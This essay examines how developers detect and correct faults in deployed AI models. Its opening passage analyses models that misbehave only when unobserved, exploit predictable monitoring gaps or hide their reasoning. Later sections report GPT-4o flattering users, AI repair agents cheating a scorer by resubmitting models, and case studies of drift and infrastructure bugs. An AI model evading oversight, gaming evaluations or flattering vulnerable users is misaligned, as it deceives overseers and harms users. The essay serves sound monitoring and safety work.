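A larger sample no longer shortens the wait to detect a fault if a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody will check. Such a model produces no cases in the sessions the developer can examine, so the developer sees none of the misbehaviour, however much traffic it samples. The rule of three then gives a reassuring limit on the rate of misbehaviour, but that limit applies only to behaviour under observation. Grading ten times as many responses makes the limit ten times lower without extending it to unobserved behaviour.

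A real model would sometimes misjudge whether it is being watched. Suppose it misbehaves in one in 1,000 sessions when it thinks nobody is watching, and wrongly thinks so in one in 1,000 monitored sessions. It would then misbehave in one monitored session in a million. By the rule of three, the developer would need to grade about three million monitored sessions to be fairly sure of seeing one case. If a later model made the mistake a tenth as often, the developer would need to grade about 30 million.

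Deployment simulation solves only part of this problem, because a model's behavior might depend less on whether a conversation is a test than on whether anyone will read it. Companies publish their retention terms, so a model may have learned them in training. If it could also detect which service a request came through, it might behave well in consumer chats and in replays of them, but misbehave under a zero-retention contract. This is speculative, but a developer couldn't rule it out by replaying more consumer chats.

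Developers can make monitoring hard to predict. A model that can't tell which sessions the developer will examine risks exposure whenever it misbehaves. Random sampling helps, as do automated checks that cover every access route. Monitoring is easier to predict when its gaps follow public contract terms.

Developers can also read the model's reasoning. To behave differently when watched, a model must judge whether it is being watched, and on a complicated task it may write that judgment down. A developer could learn more from one transcript in which a model plans around its monitor than from a million harmless answers. But the model may hide its reasoning or write a cover story, as Mills's sources say has happened. Training may also have made behaving differently when watched so habitual that the model doesn't need to reason about it.

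In principle, researchers could get around this by examining the model's internal states. They could train an activation probe on sessions in which the model has strong evidence that someone is watching and sessions in which it has strong evidence that no one is. They could then check whether behaviour gets worse as the probe's reading moves towards "unwatched". A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, and it can run without storing any text, so it is compatible with zero retention. However, there are few confirmed cases of models concealing faults, so researchers would have to train the probe on staged examples, and a model that is really concealing a fault may represent the situation differently.

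Researchers could also test for concealment directly, by giving a model the same tasks with and without convincing evidence that nobody keeps records. A clear difference in its behaviour would be strong evidence of concealment. If there were no difference, the model might not be concealing anything, or it might have detected that the evidence was staged, so researchers would also want to check its reasoning and internal states.

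These replies are good reasons to spend part of a monitoring budget on examining reasoning and internal states instead of on ever larger samples of answers. They apply only where the developer runs the model or has access to what it computes. When someone runs a private copy of downloaded weights, the developer can inspect neither the reasoning nor the internal states.

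## From first signal to fix: four corrections timed

A developer that knows about a fault in a deployed model can change the system prompt, update a classifier, roll the model back, retrain it or withdraw it. The quickest repairs leave the fault in the model and only limit how often users encounter it. Fixing the model itself takes longer, and retraining usually requires the developer to understand the fault first.

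### Five repairs, from quick to deep

The system prompt is the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in an evening, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour.

A new prompt can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added on 16 April 2026, for its coding agent to keep most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

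Updating a classifier takes longer if staff have to retrain it. Anthropic spent several weeks retraining Fable 5's biology classifier. A developer can also use a detector to send risky messages to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing such a system for sensitive and emotional conversations in ChatGPT. The system switches models one message at a time, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

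A rollback is often faster than a new classifier, and the developer doesn't need to know what caused the fault. But users lose the newer version's improvements, and the older version may have a milder form of the same fault.

Retraining can remove a fault while keeping the improvements. But if the developer doesn't know which part of the training caused the fault, retraining is the repair most likely to go wrong, because the developer may repeat that part.

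OpenAI could easily pause its long-running model in July 2026 because only employees were using it. Withdrawing GPT-4o took much longer. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) later set its retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, but made no change at that time for developers using the model through the API.

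### AI agents that retrain models

Retraining may soon become much faster for faults that are already well described. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks.

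Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a scoring rule. The agent knew which benchmarks it had to improve but never saw their test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

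share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest form of a fault.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The selected methods reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas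 after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The difference in cost is more informative, as an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. In a test closer to commercial practice, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents had been optimising against the same auditing tool that produced this score, so it may overstate how well the repair would work elsewhere.

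The method depends on a good description of the fault. Chen and colleagues note that for unknown or rare failures, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". A single benchmark isn't enough, because gains from optimising for one alone did not generalise. Before agents can start on a new fault, somebody has to define it, collect examples from several settings, build a grader that recognises them and set aside a separate test. Most of this has to come from monitoring, since the developer may never have seen the fault before release. Chen and colleagues suggest software that would turn a few transcripts of a new fault into a realistic test, but have not built it.

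An incomplete description of a fault could be worse than none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is aligned. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures with established benchmarks. But if a developer's benchmark covers flattery about business plans and omits flattery about delusions, agents could earn an excellent score without correcting the more dangerous kind.

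The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating, but the cheating is still a good reason to check an automated repair on data that the agents couldn't influence.

In the four corrections that follow, developers did this work themselves. None of the faults was misuse, so banning accounts would not have helped.

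### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

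The first signal came before the release, when a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the new version by hand and found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's formal tests, but none of the tests in the release process measured flattery. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compared the new version, given to a small group of users, with the old one. Those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI sided with the users over its testers and released the update.

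The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied on signs of user approval, so any extra flattery that users enjoyed would have counted as an improvement. The testers' opinion was the only evidence that didn't depend on how much users liked the answers.

The GPT‑4o update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI had decided to act by Sunday and changed the system prompt late that night. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours over it to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in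 GPT‑4o*.

Detection and repair were fast, but the other stages were weaker. OpenAI published no rate of flattery for the faulty version. On 2 May, it attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings had probably amplified the effect. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes.

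The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was too flattering as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly made the same complaint about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The first published evidence of a deeper correction came on 7 August with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained using a flattery score as part of the reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the average flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

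The live figures are the better evidence, because they came from a random sample of responses and compared two models in real use. But they may overstate the improvement if OpenAI used similar graders for the reward and the measurement. OpenAI also didn't compare the April update with the version it restored, which it could have done by replaying the same conversations with both, as in deployment simulation.

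### The goblin habit, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI took about four months to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins, whereas flattery had become obvious in a weekend. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked them to include those words in the check.

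The increase was easy to measure because a simple program can count words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming, which was reasonable for a harmless word, but as a result nobody looked for the cause while the company trained its next models.

With GPT-5.4, launched by mid-March 2026, employees and users noticed a larger rise. This time staff examined where the mentions came from. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy setting as without it:

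(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

The setting's prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, staff used Codex to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

This didn't explain the third of mentions that came from other settings, where OpenAI had never applied the reward. Staff tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both. They concluded that the style had spread from one setting to the whole model. OpenAI also reuses some model outputs as training examples, which can reinforce a habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins,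 and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used those words less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed this when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex.

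For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to the quickest fix, an added instruction not to mention any of these creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which shows that the model still has the habit.

This case is one of the clearest public examples of drift across model versions. The same process could spread something harmful, such as a tendency to agree with users, from one personality setting to all the others. That would be harder to trace because a simple word count would not reveal it. OpenAI's account, published on 29 April, has no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair, so it is better evidence for the effect of retiring the setting than of changing the training.

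### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure, August and September 2025

A deployed model can get worse without being retrained. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

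The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third affected how the software chooses the next token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. On Google's TPU chips, a fast, approximate method of making this shortlist sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround had hidden this error since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

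Anthropic had a similar episode in Claude Code in spring 2026, and its account gives dates for three more changes.

| Change | Began | Repaired | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Best token dropped, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Best token dropped, Claude Opus 3 | 25 August 2025 | 12 September | 18 |
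| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code told to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The last column is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to find each fault, because it usually gives the date of the repair rather than the discovery. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the token fault one day later. The repair for the first fault did not reach every platform until 18 September.

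In 2025 users detected the problem before Anthropic's tests did. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores hardly changed. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The token fault was especially difficult because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

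Developers can avoid some of this conflict with checks that don't require anyone to read a conversation. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change, and a similar automatic check could run on live answers. Such a check can catch Thai letters in an English reply, but it is of little use for detecting an answer that is only slightly less intelligent.

Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty changes and replaced the approximate shortlist with an exact one. Retraining Claude would have been the wrong repair because the model's weights were fine. A developer has to know where a fault is, as well as its symptoms, to choose the right repair. One who gave retraining agents only the complaints about bad answers could waste days or even damage a model that was working properly.

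Anthropic verified some fixes better than others. It couldn't reproduce the token fault in Sonnet 4 and rolled that model's software back as a precaution, so it can't be sure what it corrected there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and criticised Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations of the model.

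Events in spring 2026 partly support this criticism. After the first episode, Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Yet when users complained about Claude Code in early March, the company's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem, and staff struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find the causes. Fortune (2026) criticised the company's slow response to the complaints.

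The two episodes are not strictly comparable. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and related products but not the developer interface, and the reduced reasoning was a deliberate choice that Anthropic reversed after users objected. Still, fixing one set of faults does not guarantee that a developer's monitoring will catch the next.

### ChatGPT and users in distress, March to October 2025

The slowest of the four corrections concerned the most serious harm. In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. This fault harmed users who weren't misusing ChatGPT, but OpenAI's monitoring was directed at misuse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations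 and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Much of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

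That month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced plans to send sensitive conversations to OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI deployed a retrained default model on 3 October, about six months after the emails.

#### How common the conversations were

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates the percentages of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

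| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures describe the users' condition and don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly or caused the distress. They are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000, false alarms would account for half of the 0.01% in the first row. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially.

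#### How much the update improved the answers

OpenAI measured the improvement by estimating the change in live traffic, having clinicians rate more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and running automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The percentages in the last column are the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's guidelines.

| Area | Fall in poor answers, live traffic | Fall in poor answers, clinicians' ratings | Automated test, before and after |
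|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved in every area, which is fairly strong evidence that the update helped, but the size of the improvement differs between them. The live and automated figures compare the October model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. If the August model was already better than GPT-4o, as OpenAI's other results suggest, the clinicians would presumably have found an even smaller gain over the August model.

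The automated scores probably overstate the update's improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models handled badly. Such tests leave out cases where the old model did well and the new one may do worse. OpenAI also used its written definitions of good and bad answers to teach the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated scores, though clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

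The live figures come closest to showing whether the correction worked, but OpenAI published only the 65% fall in poor answers, not the rate before or after it. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many people still receive poor answers. If 10% of answers to people showing suicidal intent were poor in August, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, but if 40% were poor, it would leave 14%.

Most of the other safety scores in the addendum improved, but the rate of false answers on a factual test rose from 49% to 52%. This increase may be noise or a small side effect of the retraining.

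#### What outsiders disputed

Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified the problematic exchanges, or explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. It also criticised OpenAI for publishing a single snapshot without committing to regular updates. That criticism is sound, because verification requires repeating the same measurement over time. OpenAI had itself warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these. Platformer welcomed the figures but also hoped for new data in six months or a year.

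Some mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. OpenAI's 0.07% figure covers signs of psychosis in a given week, which are much rarer than proneness to delusions, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But the higher figure suggests that a count of visible emergencies misses people whom the model is gradually making worse.

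Outside tests offer some evidence that the repair worked. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found in October that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI reports that its latest models were over 95% reliable in its own tests of long conversations. It has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but still describes this as a difficult, long-term challenge.

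The improvement could also erode, because some users found the safer model cold. In October Turley told staff that it wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again, with a choice of personalities. A developer under this pressure needs to repeat its measurements after every change in tone, especially since the Nerdy setting later changed how the model behaved for users who hadn't chosen it.

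### The four cases by stage

In all four cases, people noticed the fault before an automated monitor did. The fastest repairs restored an earlier state of the system. The table gives the main evidence for each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o's flattery | Goblin habit | Claude infrastructure bugs | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Testers before release, then users within a day or so | Users and a researcher, November 2025 | Users, August 2025 | Emails to executives, March 2025 |
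| Measurement | No rate for the faulty version | Word counts, November 2025 | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Estimates published in October 2025 |
| Diagnosis | Tentative, published on 2 May | About four months | Complicated by overlapping faults and privacy limits | Partial: excessive validation, and safeguards that weakened in long conversations |
| Repair | New prompt and rollback within about five days, retrained model in August | Setting retired and training changed in March 2026, new prompt for GPT-5.5 | Routing fix and rollbacks, 8 to 30 days after each fault began | GPT-5 in August, routing in September, retrained model on 3 October |
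| Verification | No published check of the rollback, live comparison for GPT-5 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose in GPT-5.5 | Fault never reproduced in Sonnet 4 | 65–80% fewer poor answers by OpenAI's estimate, some support from outside tests |
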